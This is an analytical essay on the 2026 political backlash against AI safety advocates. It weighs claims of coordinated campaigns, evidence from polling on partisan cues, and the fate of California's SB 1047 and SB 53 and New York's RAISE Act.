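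Effective altruism was easy to attack. In a 2024 survey that Fortune cited, 70 percent of its members leaned left, about 69 percent were men, 75 percent were white, and the average age was 32. Some have argued for open borders or worried about the suffering of shrimp. An official who wanted voters to distrust AI regulation could get further by describing these people than by discussing how companies test their models, particularly since most Americans had never heard of the movement.

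Trump's allies also wanted to make one person the face of the movement. On September 24, *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) described a memo that had begun circulating in the White House that week. Its author, a Trump political adviser who did not work there, wrote that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". The adviser listed Amodei and his sister Daniela, whose husband, Holden Karnofsky, used to run Open Philanthropy, among the people who had built the movement's network.

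The memo is almost a textbook case of guilt by association. Karnofsky's marriage and Anthropic's early effective altruist investors are real links, and they matter for some questions about who funds evaluators. But Toby Ord and Will MacAskill started the movement in Oxford in 2009. Dario Amodei has said he is not a member, and Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that she didn't identify with the term. Anthropic has a reason to play down the links now that they are a political liability, so those denials deserve some skepticism. The adviser also included material that would not help a reader decide what to do about AI, listing abortion, veganism and civil rights for "digital minds" without tying any of them to Amodei, and bringing up Sam Bankman-Fried without connecting him to the rest.

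Curi and Caputo also show why the memo's author singled out Amodei, even though Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had also called for slowing AI development. White House officials had earlier advised against a meeting between Amodei and Trump because, one of them said, "Dario's a little too weird." If officials had objected mainly to the proposal, they would probably have criticized all four men about equally. The comparison is imperfect because Amodei made the proposal first and Anthropic had already fallen out with the administration, but his politics and personality seem to have mattered as much as his proposal.

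The administration did make arguments about policy. Officials said that slowing down would let China take the lead, and Fortune reported that they also worried about the stock market, which AI companies had driven up. A reader could weigh either argument without knowing anything about effective altruists. But the memes, the memo, the remarks about ideology and much of the reply to Coxon were about the people worried about AI risk.

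His warning still reached people. Johnston cited polling by Blue Rose Research suggesting that the issue gained more importance with the public in one week than over the previous year, and later polls found no sign that the attacks had reduced concern. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator who generally opposes AI regulation, called the thread "scary as hell". The White House softened its tone later in the fall.

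### Was the backlash organized?

Safety advocates suspected that the AI industry was behind the attacks. Tyler Johnston published the most detailed attempt to show this on September 25 in the newsletter Model Republic. He was studying his own side's opponents, as he had founded the Midas Project, the one-person watchdog that OpenAI had subpoenaed the year before.

Johnston used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts from X and to identify dozens of accounts that had promoted the case against AI safety. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, including calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", connecting AI safety to the "woke left", and criticizing the evaluation group METR. All nine became much more common after Coxon's thread and Amodei's essay. Many of the busiest accounts belonged to the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the All-In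 podcast, or political groups such as Leading the Future, the super PAC network that Andreessen Horowitz helps fund.

The White House publicly reposted the Pentagon's slogan, which shows that the administration was running a campaign. Readers who saw these accounts separately might not have known that several of them shared a financial interest in avoiding regulation.

But Johnston chose the accounts because they promoted the narrative, and he had no matched sample from the other side. Suppose that half of the accounts that post about AI policy every day belong to people with a job or a donor in the field. Johnston would find industry ties in about half of the attackers even if none of them had ever spoken to each other, and he would find just as many among the defenders. The sharp rise in posts doesn't show coordination either, because people who already disliked AI safety would all post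 more after an event with 170 million views, even without coordinating.

His categories also mix attacks on people with arguments about policy. One of the nine lines was that existing liability law can take the place of new regulation. That may be wrong, but critics of personal attacks should welcome this kind of reply, and counting it as part of a "backlash" makes the campaign look larger. Johnston did report findings that fit his theory badly. Some of the heaviest posters had no known industry ties, and a few were left-wing commentators who dismissed safety fears as hype. He also acknowledged that well-funded groups promote warnings about AI and deserve skepticism.

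Anyone can check that the posts are real, but readers have to trust Johnston's choice of accounts and his labeling of the posts, so his job matters more there. A better test would start with every account above a certain size that mentioned Coxon, whichever side it took. People who had not seen the posts would record each account's financial ties, and the researcher would compare the two sides. Evidence of instructions would be better still. The White House memo comes closest, but it began circulating about a week after the attacks started, so it can't have prompted them.

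### Was the warning organized?

On October 29, the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, made the opposite charge. Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, alleged a "premeditated effort" by Silicon Valley's effective altruists to win support for a government-mandated slowdown. In Wang's account, they had exploited the Hugging Face attack, an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, and Coxon's resignation.

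Wang started with a timeline. OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 21. Two days later Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, each introduced a bill on advanced AI. Anthropic was the second-largest contributor to Lieu's campaign committee and the largest to Obernolte's. On July 28 more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed the letter, with organizational support from the nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode.

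The donations matter because they give voters a reason to check whether either bill favors Anthropic. Most of the other evidence consists of indirect connections between people. Page Hedley, who leads Guidelight with Steven Adler, spoke at an effective altruism conference in 2016 and was later a director at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund. But Hedley worked at Longview in 2024 and 2025, more than a year after FTX collapsed. Adler had worked at the Roots of Progress Institute, and Wang called its founder a fellow effective altruist. The institute exists to promote optimism about technological progress, so Adler's work there is weak evidence of a plot to slow technology down.

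Wang's method has the same flaw as Johnston's. He started with people who had supported a slowdown and looked for links to effective altruism, without checking how common such links are among people who opposed it or had nothing to do with it. Effective altruist donors have funded much of the AI safety field, so almost any group in it will have such a link, whether or not it planned anything with the others. The letter's organizers had also named the two nonprofits publicly. Advocates normally publicize alarming events soon after they happen, and a premeditated effort would have left some trace from before July 21.

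Suspicion of effective altruist money was common before Coxon resigned. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reported that effective altruists had played a part in the origins of Humans First, a campaign aimed at conservatives, and that some Trump allies wondered whether it was "astroturf", meaning a fake grassroots movement. More than 60 Trump loyalists, including Steve Bannon, signed the campaign's letter asking Trump to examine and approve the most powerful AI models before their release. Effective altruist funding might explain who drafted the letter and paid for the campaign, but not why Bannon, who shares almost none of effective altruists' other views, agreed to sign.

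## Whether the public follows its leaders on AI

In 2026, Republicans got conflicting guidance on AI from their movement's leaders. Trump dismissed the danger, while Steve Bannon wanted the government to act on it. Political scientists use the term "elite cue" for a signal from a party or public figure that people rely on to decide what they think about an issue. Few voters have time to study AI regulation, so someone who trusts Trump may adopt his view, and someone who dislikes him may adopt the opposite one. If enough voters do this, officials who attack effective altruists could change public opinion on AI without giving any reason to think AI is safe.

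### Experiments on party cues

In *Party Over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen asked American undergraduates to judge welfare programs. A generous version paid a family with one child about $800 a month, and a strict one about $250. Among students who knew only the details, liberals preferred the generous program and conservatives the strict one. Students who also learned which party supported a program sided with their own party almost regardless of what the program offered. Most denied that the party had influenced them, though they thought it would influence other people, especially their opponents.

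For *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope told some people that Trump held the liberal view on issues such as the minimum wage, and told others that he held the conservative one. Both statements were true, because Trump had taken both positions. Republicans tended to move toward whichever view they were told he held. Strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, self-described conservatives and people who knew little about politics were the most likely to follow him.

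Arguments can still persuade people whose party leader disagrees with them. Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand tested this in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023). They gave 4,531 Americans arguments and evidence on 24 policy issues, and told some of them that their own party's leader, Trump or Joe Biden, disagreed. The leader's view often moved people more than the argument did, but the argument moved people about as much when their leader opposed it as when they heard nothing from him.

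Suppose an argument for testing AI models raises support among Republicans by 5 points, and hearing that Trump opposes testing lowers it by 8. If the two effects are independent, support among Republicans who encounter both falls by 3 points. If Trump's opposition stopped the argument from persuading them, support would fall by 8. Tappin and colleagues found that the effects were independent, which means that people who warn about AI can still persuade Republicans after the president has dismissed the warning, though they may start from a lower level of support.

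Participants in an experiment are sure to see the cue, but people in ordinary life may not. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller argued that when leaders disagree along party lines, the voters who follow politics closely polarize most, because they are the ones who hear what their leaders think. People who know little about politics may be easier to move once they hear a cue, but they are less likely to hear it. They may also never see the opposing argument that Tappin and colleagues showed their participants.

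### How climate change became partisan

Climate change is the obvious precedent for a scientific warning becoming a party issue. In the late 1990s, Gallup found Republicans and Democrats about equally likely to say that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, the share who said so was more than 30 points higher among Democrats.

Republican voters seem to have become more skeptical about climate change partly in reaction against Democratic leaders, in addition to following their own. Many accounts instead blame industry-funded skeptics and the Republican politicians who repeated their claims. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula compared decades of climate coverage with public opinion in *Party Cues in the News* (2021). They found that Democratic politicians were prominent in the coverage, and that increases in their prominence came before increases in skepticism among Republican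 voters. That order is suggestive but not conclusive, because Democrats may have spoken more when a treaty or a climate bill was pending, and the prospect of higher energy prices could have put Republicans off by itself.

If Merkley and Stecula are right, AI safety could lose Republican voters because most of the politicians who support it in the news are Democrats, even if no Republican argues against it. The White House memo that linked Dario Amodei's circle to abortion and veganism invited this reaction by presenting warnings about AI to Republicans as coming from their political opponents. In autumn 2026, however, most of the people giving those warnings were researchers and executives, and Republicans such as Ted Cruz took them seriously. Democrats had no common position for anyone to react against, and Rothschild (2026) described them as "all over the map" in *Voters give edge to GOP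 over Dems on AI*.

### Concern about AI

Polls on AI measure at least three things that headlines tend to mix up: how worried people are, whether they want rules, and what they think of the politicians and companies involved. The gap between the political parties is much larger on some of these than on others.

In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 adults, almost equal shares of Republicans and Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI (Anderson and Bishop, 2025, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*). Republicans had been more concerned, but concern had risen among Democrats since 2021 and fallen among Republicans since 2023.

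Later surveys asked different questions and found Democrats well ahead. The table draws on YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), the AP-NORC poll described in Ortutay and Sanders's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), and ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026).

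| View | Date | Democrats | Republicans | Democrats minus Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew) | 2023 | 46% | 59% | −13 |
| The same question (Pew) | June 2025 | 51% | 50% | +1 |
| AI's risks are very serious (YouGov) | September 18–21, 2026 | 53% | 29% | +24 |
| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC) | September 24–28, 2026 | about 75% | about 50% | about +25 |
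| AI is bad for society (ABC/Post/Ipsos) | October 2026 | 63% | 47% | +16 |
| High risk that AI causes human extinction (ABC/Post/Ipsos) | October 2026 | 40% | 24% | +16 |

Only the two Pew rows measure a trend. The jump from 1 point to 24 is between different questions and could come largely from their wording. The Pew figures show that Republicans had begun to relax about AI well before anyone at the White House attacked effective altruists over Coxon's warning. Trump's enthusiasm for AI may have contributed, but Pew's surveys are too far apart to show whether the change began when he returned to office.

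A president can also affect these answers without saying anything about AI. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a survey in which 44 percent of people who felt good about their own finances or the American economy were mainly hopeful about AI, and 29 percent were mainly anxious. Among the economically anxious, 23 percent were mainly hopeful and 49 percent mainly anxious. Partisans usually feel better about the economy when their own party holds the White House, so part of the partisan gap over AI may come from how people feel about the economy.

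The parties disagreed most when a question about AI involved an older dispute between them. In the ABC poll, 66 percent of Democrats and 36 percent of Republicans saw a high risk that AI would increase economic inequality. But majorities of both parties saw a high risk that it would break into secure computer systems and that it would eliminate many jobs. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) found something similar in a survey of 1,756 Americans. People strongly supported adjusting AI systems' answers for accuracy and safety. They were more cautious about adjustments meant to portray a better society, and their views on these depended more on political ideology.

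### Support for rules

Most Republicans want more regulation of AI, even though they worry about it less than Democrats do. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) reports a survey of 1,330 American citizens from before the September attacks. Three other polls came out after the attacks. *AI ANXIETY* (The Yeshiva World, 2026) summarizes one by CNN, and *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, covers one by Reuters and Ipsos. The third is from Navigator Research, a progressive polling group.

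| View | Date | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg) | February 17–March 20 | 77% | 72% | 53% | 24 |
| Federal government has not done enough (CNN) | Released September 24 | 85% | 67% | 63% | 22 |
| Supports stricter government regulation (Reuters/Ipsos) | Ended October 5 | 80% | not given | 61% | 19 |
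| Wants more regulation (Navigator) | October | 74% | 56% | 61% | 13 |

"More regulation" is easy to support because the phrase doesn't specify a law or a drawback. But in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86 percent of adults still favored making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. People hesitate more when the drawback is falling behind China. In a Politico poll that Goddard (2026) summarized in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, 63 percent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But respondents split over whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries, and Trump's voters especially wanted to keep the lead. An opponent of regulation could therefore divide the public with an argument about China, without attacking anyone's character.

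### Approval of leaders and companies

Questions that name a politician produce much larger partisan gaps. Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat whom Trump defeated in 2024, would have done a better job than Trump on eight issues. On AI regulation, 73 percent of Democrats said she would have, compared with 8 percent of Republicans. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, which led the researchers to call AI relatively unpolarized. But it was nearly three times the gap in the same survey over whether the government had done too little.

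The best evidence on whether Republicans knew Trump's position comes from a survey of 1,007 likely voters on September 15 and 16, just after he used the word "hoax". *Trump and AI* (2026), the single page of results, doesn't name the pollster or say who paid for the survey, so it deserves less weight than the others. Eighty percent of Democrats and 73 percent of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation. Only 42 percent of Republicans thought Trump put innovation first, while 28 percent thought he put safety first and 30 percent weren't sure. So most Republicans either didn't know his position or thought it was the opposite.

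Trump's cue also became less clear. On September 29 he announced that AI companies had agreed to voluntary measures, including outside safety assessments, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026).

Republicans' approval of Trump did not always extend to his handling of AI. In the mid-September survey, 77 percent of Republicans approved of his performance as president, but only 40 percent approved of his AI policy and 42 percent weren't sure. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, about a third of Republicans said his administration wasn't taking the risks of AI seriously enough. Ortutay and Sanders report that 67 percent of all adults disapproved of his handling of AI.

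Neither party had clearly won the public's trust on AI. Rothschild reported a New York Times/Siena poll, released on September 15, in which voters trusted Republicans over Democrats on the issue by 42 to 40 percent, a difference within the margin of error. Two weeks later Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) had Democrats ahead by 42 to 29. Trump's response to the warnings may have cost Republicans some trust between the two polls, but Quinnipiac also counted the 13 percent who volunteered that there was no difference between the parties, and many of them might otherwise have picked a side. In the AP-NORC poll, about four in ten adults trusted neither party on AI, and only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better on the issue.

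Republicans and Democrats disagree more about some AI companies than others. The Washington Times (2026) reported in May that OpenAI's score in the Axios Harris ratings of corporate reputations was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and that the difference was 12 points by 2026. For Anthropic, which the survey covered for the first time, the difference was 1 point. Such a small difference is surprising, because the president and the defense secretary had ordered federal agencies that year to stop using Anthropic's products. Some respondents may have answered before the order, and others may never have heard of it.

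People can also distrust those who warn them about AI and still believe the warnings. In Quinnipiac University Poll's late-September survey, 74 percent of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 73 percent were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, so at least 47 percent held both views. Amodei's critics could therefore reduce the public's trust in him without making people less worried about AI.

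### Officials

Officials might split along party lines before voters do, since they pay more attention to party leaders and risk more by breaking with them. The best survey of officials on AI found the parties moving closer together. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected officials in counties, towns and cities in spring 2022 and 504 a year later, after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Agreement that government should regulate AI rose from 75 to 84 percent among Democrats and from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans, cutting the gap from 32 points to 16.

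The narrowing between the parties may be partly chance, because the two waves covered different people and the difference between the parties' changes was not statistically significant. The rise in support across all officials was significant.

Hatz and colleagues found that officials of both parties expected similar effects from AI and disagreed mainly about policy, especially policies the parties had fought about for decades. They estimated that Republicans' support, on a five-point scale, was about 1.7 points lower than Democrats' for a universal basic income and 1.3 lower for higher corporate taxes. The difference was about 0.6 for requiring deployed AI systems to be safe, robust and fair. A bill that combined safety testing with new taxes or benefits would probably lose the support of Republican officials who might have backed the testing alone.

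These officials answered before Trump's second term, and few of them expected to make decisions about AI soon. National politicians send most of the cues that voters hear, and they face more pressure from party leaders, donors and AI companies than county commissioners do.

### Had the public split by late 2026?

By late October 2026, Americans had split along party lines over Trump's handling of AI and, to a lesser extent, over how worried to be about it. Majorities of both parties thought government should do more. The parties were less divided than they had been over climate change in 2008. But they also started close together on climate change, and AI was still a minor issue for most voters, so their opinions may not be firm.

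Navigator's polls found that support for more regulation of AI rose from 60 percent in December 2025 to 66 percent in October 2026. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reports that the share of likely voters who thought the government needed to regulate AI rose from 61 percent in March to 64 percent in mid-September. That rise could be chance, because the margin of error is about 3 points for each poll and about 4 for the change between them. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives changed little from March to late September, when it was 53 percent. None of these measures fell after the attacks.

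Attention to AI rose much faster than support for regulating it. The share of Americans who put AI among the top five issues for the president and Congress went from 7 percent in December to 11 percent in August, 16 percent in September and 21 percent in October, according to Navigator Research. The cost of living was still far ahead, at 61 percent. In the CNN poll, nearly two-thirds of registered voters said that AI and data centers would be extremely or very important to their vote for Congress, but they didn't have to choose between issues.

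A rise in concern between August and October can't be traced to a particular cause, because the warnings from Coxon and Amodei and the administration's first attacks all came within about ten days of each other. The attacks might have lowered concern among people who saw them, but by less than the warnings raised it.

A Republican president's cue should move Republicans most, so if they had followed Trump, the partisan gap over regulation should have widened after September 14. The closest available comparison is between the Annenberg and CNN polls, which asked similar questions six months apart. Democratic agreement was 8 points higher in the later poll and Republican agreement 10 points higher, so the gap went from 24 points to 22. However, different organizations ran the polls and worded the questions differently.

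Even two identical polls would detect only large effects. A national poll of 1,000 people might include 350 Democrats and 350 Republicans, which gives each party's figure a margin of error of about 5 points. The gap between the parties then has a margin of about 7 points, and a change in that gap between two polls has a margin of about 10. Trump could have shifted Republicans by 5 points without any of these surveys detecting it.

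Pollsters could get a clearer answer by interviewing the same people repeatedly, or by adapting Barber and Pope's experiment to AI policy. In the experiment, they would tell some Republicans that Trump had called AI fears a hoax, tell others that he had announced safety commitments from AI companies, and tell the rest nothing, then ask them all about the same rule. They could also test the effect of attacks on effective altruists separately by adding a group that read the Pentagon's slogan but heard nothing about Trump's position.

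## How fights over people affect legislation

Legislators can react to a fight over people long before voters do. Such a fight could make a law worse in at least three ways. It could take up time that legislators and their staff should spend on the bill's text. It could break up a coalition that agrees on a clause, if some members refuse to support anything the others support. Or it could lead to public attacks on one legislator that make the rest avoid the subject.

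The effect of these fights on legislation is hard to prove, because bills also fail or get narrowed for other reasons. Companies lobby against them, some legislators dislike all regulation, others fear falling behind China, and some bills have real flaws.

### Scoring a debate

*Measuring Political Deliberation* (Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2003) introduced the Discourse Quality Index, which measures how well legislators argue by scoring their speeches against the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's standards for a fair discussion. Coders split a debate into speeches and look in each one for a demand, meaning a proposal about what the legislature should or shouldn't decide. They score only the parts that contain a demand, using seven indicators.

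| Indicator | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | 0: someone cuts the speaker off | 1: the speaker takes part normally |
| Level of justification | 0: no reason for the demand | 3: at least two complete reasons |
| Content of justification | 0: appeals to a group's interests | 2: appeals to the common good |
| Respect for the groups a policy would help | 0: only negative remarks | 2: at least one positive remark |
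| Respect for other speakers' demands | 0: only negative remarks | 2: at least one positive remark |
| Respect for counterarguments | 0: ignores them | 3: acknowledges and values them |
| Constructive politics | 0: no move toward compromise | 2: offers a compromise on the matter at hand |

A reason is complete if it explains how the proposal would bring about the benefit. In the debate that Steenbergen and colleagues used as a trial, one member argued that taxing men and women separately would help abused women find the courage to leave home. This argument gives one complete reason, so it scores 2 for justification.

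The trial debate, on policies for women, took place in the British House of Commons in February 1998. Two of the index's designers independently coded the 56 relevant speeches and agreed on 461 of 504 judgments, or 91.5 percent. They agreed on the level of justification only 73 percent of the time. Coders who hadn't helped write the instructions might agree less.

The index is awkward for studying personal attacks because it gives the same score, 1 out of 3, to a speaker who acknowledges a counterargument but disparages it and to one who disparages the people making it. In the Commons debate, a Labour member pointed out that positive discrimination was illegal in Britain. A Conservative replied that the Labour member knew all about that, since her party had broken the law with its women-only shortlists. The coders gave the reply a 1. To count personal attacks, a researcher would have to split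 that score in two.

Some of the damage would not show up in the scores. Coders would set aside a speech that only attacks a bill's sponsor, because it contains no demand, and the time lost to it would go uncounted unless somebody also timed the discarded parts. Coders also couldn't count speeches that legislators were too frightened to give.

Steenbergen and colleagues also left out one of Habermas's standards, sincerity, because judging it means guessing at a speaker's true preferences. An accusation of regulatory capture is often an accusation of insincerity, so the index can't be used to judge whether the accusation is fair. They did not test whether better debates lead to better laws, a question on which they said theorists disagree. Nobody seems to have published index scores for the fights over AI bills, which happened largely on X, in open letters and in advertisements.

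### California's SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in 2024. According to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, the bill would have covered AI models that cost at least $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations, as well as modified versions that cost another $10 million. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable if models under their control caused harm or imminent threats to public safety. Developers would also have had to be able to turn those models off. Other clauses would have protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

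In California, outside groups can sponsor a bill, which usually means helping to write and promote it. One sponsor of this bill was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that the machine learning researcher Dan Hendrycks directs and that had received money from Open Philanthropy. Opponents presented the bill as the work of effective altruists and Wiener as the politician carrying it for them. They also pointed out that Hendrycks had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sells AI security testing and might have gained customers from the law.

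Under the relevance test for conflicts of interest, Hendrycks's stake in Gray Swan was a fair reason to discount his word on how much testing was needed. Readers could judge for themselves whether the shutdown requirement would work, so the stake was no reason to think it wouldn't. Hendrycks announced that summer that he would give up the stake, so the scrutiny did some good.

The best evidence that the quarrel used up time concerns an exaggerated claim about the bill rather than an attack on a person. Opponents said that developers could go to prison if someone misused their models. The bill made it perjury to lie to the state in a safety certification, which is much narrower, and Wiener spent part of July publicly correcting the claim. In August he removed the perjury clause, apparently because of the exaggeration, though companies that lied to the state would still have faced civil penalties.

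Wiener accepted several other amendments that month, most of them in response to substantive objections. Companies thought the attorney general had too much power to sue before any harm had occurred, and developers of open models feared liability for what strangers did with modified copies. Legislators and lobbyists were evidently discussing the bill's content while others argued about effective altruism.

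The coalition behind the bill also grew during the fight. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed it, and so did Elon Musk. After the veto, Wiener's office issued a press release with statements from two sponsors with very different interests. Nathan Calvin, whom OpenAI would subpoena a year later, spoke for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and warned of catastrophe. The other sponsor was Economic Security California Action, which works mainly on economic policy. It is hard to find allies who left because of the attacks on effective altruists.

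Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In the veto message, Newsom (2024) named no supporter or movement. He objected that the bill covered models based on their cost and computing power rather than their risk. He said it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, and could give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also wanted rules based on empirical study of how AI systems were developing.

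Newsom's veto message would score well on the Discourse Quality Index. He gave complete reasons and acknowledged the value of the opposing argument, agreeing with Wiener that the state couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But his main reason is flawed. If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, a governor could ask the legislature to cover both, and it is odd to leave the large ones uncovered in the meantime. Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, also thought Newsom made the bill sound more burdensome than it was, because its safeguards mostly amounted to having a safety policy, telling the state about it and following it.

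### What survived in SB 53

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It required disclosure from large developers and kept SB 1047's whistleblower protections and its plan for CalCompute. It dropped the shutdown requirement, the special liability for harm and the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

| Question | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Does it address the stated harm? | Directly, by requiring precautions | Partly, by requiring disclosure |
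| Did its makers weigh the evidence? | Experts split: Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it, and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li opposed it | Somewhat better: it drew on a report by an expert group that Newsom had convened, with Li as one of its leaders |
| Does it apply generally? | Yes, by training cost and computing power | Yes, by computing power, with the heaviest duties depending on revenue |
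| Can competent staff carry it out? | Uncertain, since state lawyers would have had to judge safety plans | More easily, since the state mainly collects documents and reports |
| Does it outlast the people involved? | It never took effect | It was still in force in late 2026, and New York had followed it |

The 2024 and 2025 bills make a rough natural experiment. They had the same sponsor and several of the same supporters whom critics had attacked, and effective altruism was no more popular in 2025 than in 2024. If hostility to those people had killed the first bill, it should have threatened the second too, unless the second was so much milder that nobody cared who had written it.

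SB 53 is also a reason to doubt Newsom's explanation for his veto. It still uses computing power to decide which developers it covers, the feature he had criticized most, but it drops the most expensive duties for companies. Lobbying explains this pattern better than anything else. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had all opposed SB 1047, and Newsom began his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. SB 1047's real flaws, such as the uncertain position of open models, probably mattered as well.

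Newsom said he had signed more than a dozen AI bills in the 30 days before the veto, so a general dislike of regulation doesn't explain it. His veto message didn't mention competition with China, although opponents had raised it. A governor is unlikely to admit in writing that a bill's supporters had embarrassed him, so the message doesn't rule out that the attacks influenced him. But no public evidence shows that the attacks on Wiener, Hendrycks or effective altruists changed the text of either bill.

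### Alex Bores and the RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act is a better case for studying what happens to a legislator who takes up AI risk. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who used to work in the technology industry, co-wrote the act. Both chambers passed it in June 2025. It required large AI developers to have safety plans and report serious incidents, and barred them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

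That November, the super PAC network Leading the Future named Bores as its first target. He was running for the Manhattan congressional seat of Jerrold Nadler, a Democrat who was retiring. In its announcement, the network made a policy argument that state laws like his would slow American progress and help China win the race for AI.

The message to voters was more personal. One ad attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data analysis company whose software immigration authorities use to find people to deport. Bores said he had left the company because of that work. Joe Lonsdale, a Palantir co-founder, was one of the network's donors, so it is hard to believe that the donors objected to Bores's old job. Voters may reasonably care where a candidate used to work, but Bores's time at Palantir has no bearing on whether AI companies should publish safety plans.

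Both sides spent heavily on Alex Bores's race. The headline of a Greek article, hashmag.gr's *Ο πόλεμος μεσολάβησης των 27 εκατομμυρίων δολαρίων για τον Άλεξ Μπόρες*, called it a $27 million proxy war that ended in a draw. On the day of the vote, *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* (Janssen, 2026) focused on the industry's spending, so the campaign against Bores also brought him attention that few state legislators get.

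Bores lost the Democratic primary on June 23, 2026, to Micah Lasher, another state assemblyman, according to CBS News' *Assemblyman Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic House primary in NY-12*. The outcome could reasonably be called a draw, since Leading the Future kept Bores out of Congress but his law was not repealed.

Lasher's win doesn't show that the ads beat Bores. Lasher had once worked for Nadler and had much of the local party behind him, and the field also included Jack Schlossberg, John F. Kennedy's grandson. NPR's *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats* (2026) listed the role of big technology companies among the issues in the city's primaries that night, alongside Israel and generational change. Mayor Zohran Mamdani's endorsement helped three winning candidates in other districts, but he stayed out of this race, according to *‘Mensch of Manhattan’ Lasher wins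 over Bores in fight for Nadler’s seat* (Strauss, 2026). Without a poll of the same voters before and after they saw the ads, nobody can separate the ads' effect from these other influences.

The defeat of a legislator who wrote an AI bill can deter others even if the ads against him changed no votes, because other legislators will mostly remember that he wrote the bill, faced a very rich opponent and lost. Leading the Future's $100 million comes to roughly $230,000 per race if it is spread over all 435 House races, and few candidates would fear that amount. But the group could spend $10 million on each of ten races, and a legislator considering an AI bill can't know which ten it will choose.

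If this worked, ambitious legislators in places where the network was active should have proposed fewer or weaker AI bills. Nobody seems to have checked whether they did. There are some signs that it did not work. In October 2026, Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut said in *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) that Democrats should make the industry's political money an issue. That month, Bores was still criticizing OpenAI's policy proposals as vague.

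In December 2025, a month after Leading the Future had singled out Bores, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign the act on condition that legislators rewrite it. The two events may be connected. The new version dropped the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and limited the main duties to developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

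On the five questions, the rewritten act resembles SB 53. It does less about the stated harm than the original, because a company may release a dangerous model as long as it has made the required reports. It is no less general than the original. It should be easier to carry out, because it created an office in the state's financial regulator to do so, and more likely to last, because companies that already comply in California have less reason to fight it. The public record contains little about how Hochul weighed the evidence.

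Hochul had good reasons to copy California that were unrelated to Bores. Developers had lobbied her since June, and different rules in the two states would have imposed costs without making anyone safer. The argument about China would have been a reason to veto the act, not to match it to SB 53. No public evidence connects the changes to the campaign against Bores, and the personal ads ran after the terms were settled.

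### Amodei's proposals in Congress

Dario Amodei's proposals are the best test of whether a fight over a person can break a coalition, because people who dislike him want some of the same things. In September 2026 he proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that democratic governments and industry govern the pace of AI together, and that the United States seek safety agreements with China while keeping its export controls. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, followed on November 30 with an outline for legislation. Parekh (2026), in *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, a newsletter essay, explains its five principles:

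- Developers would assess the risks of every frontier model from the start of training or internal use, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or testers they license, would check models for dangers such as help with biological weapons or loss of control, and could block a release or a training run.
- Evaluators would work inside the companies, much as bank examiners do.
- A new model would have to wait before helping to build the next one. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, give the wait as 60 to 90 days.
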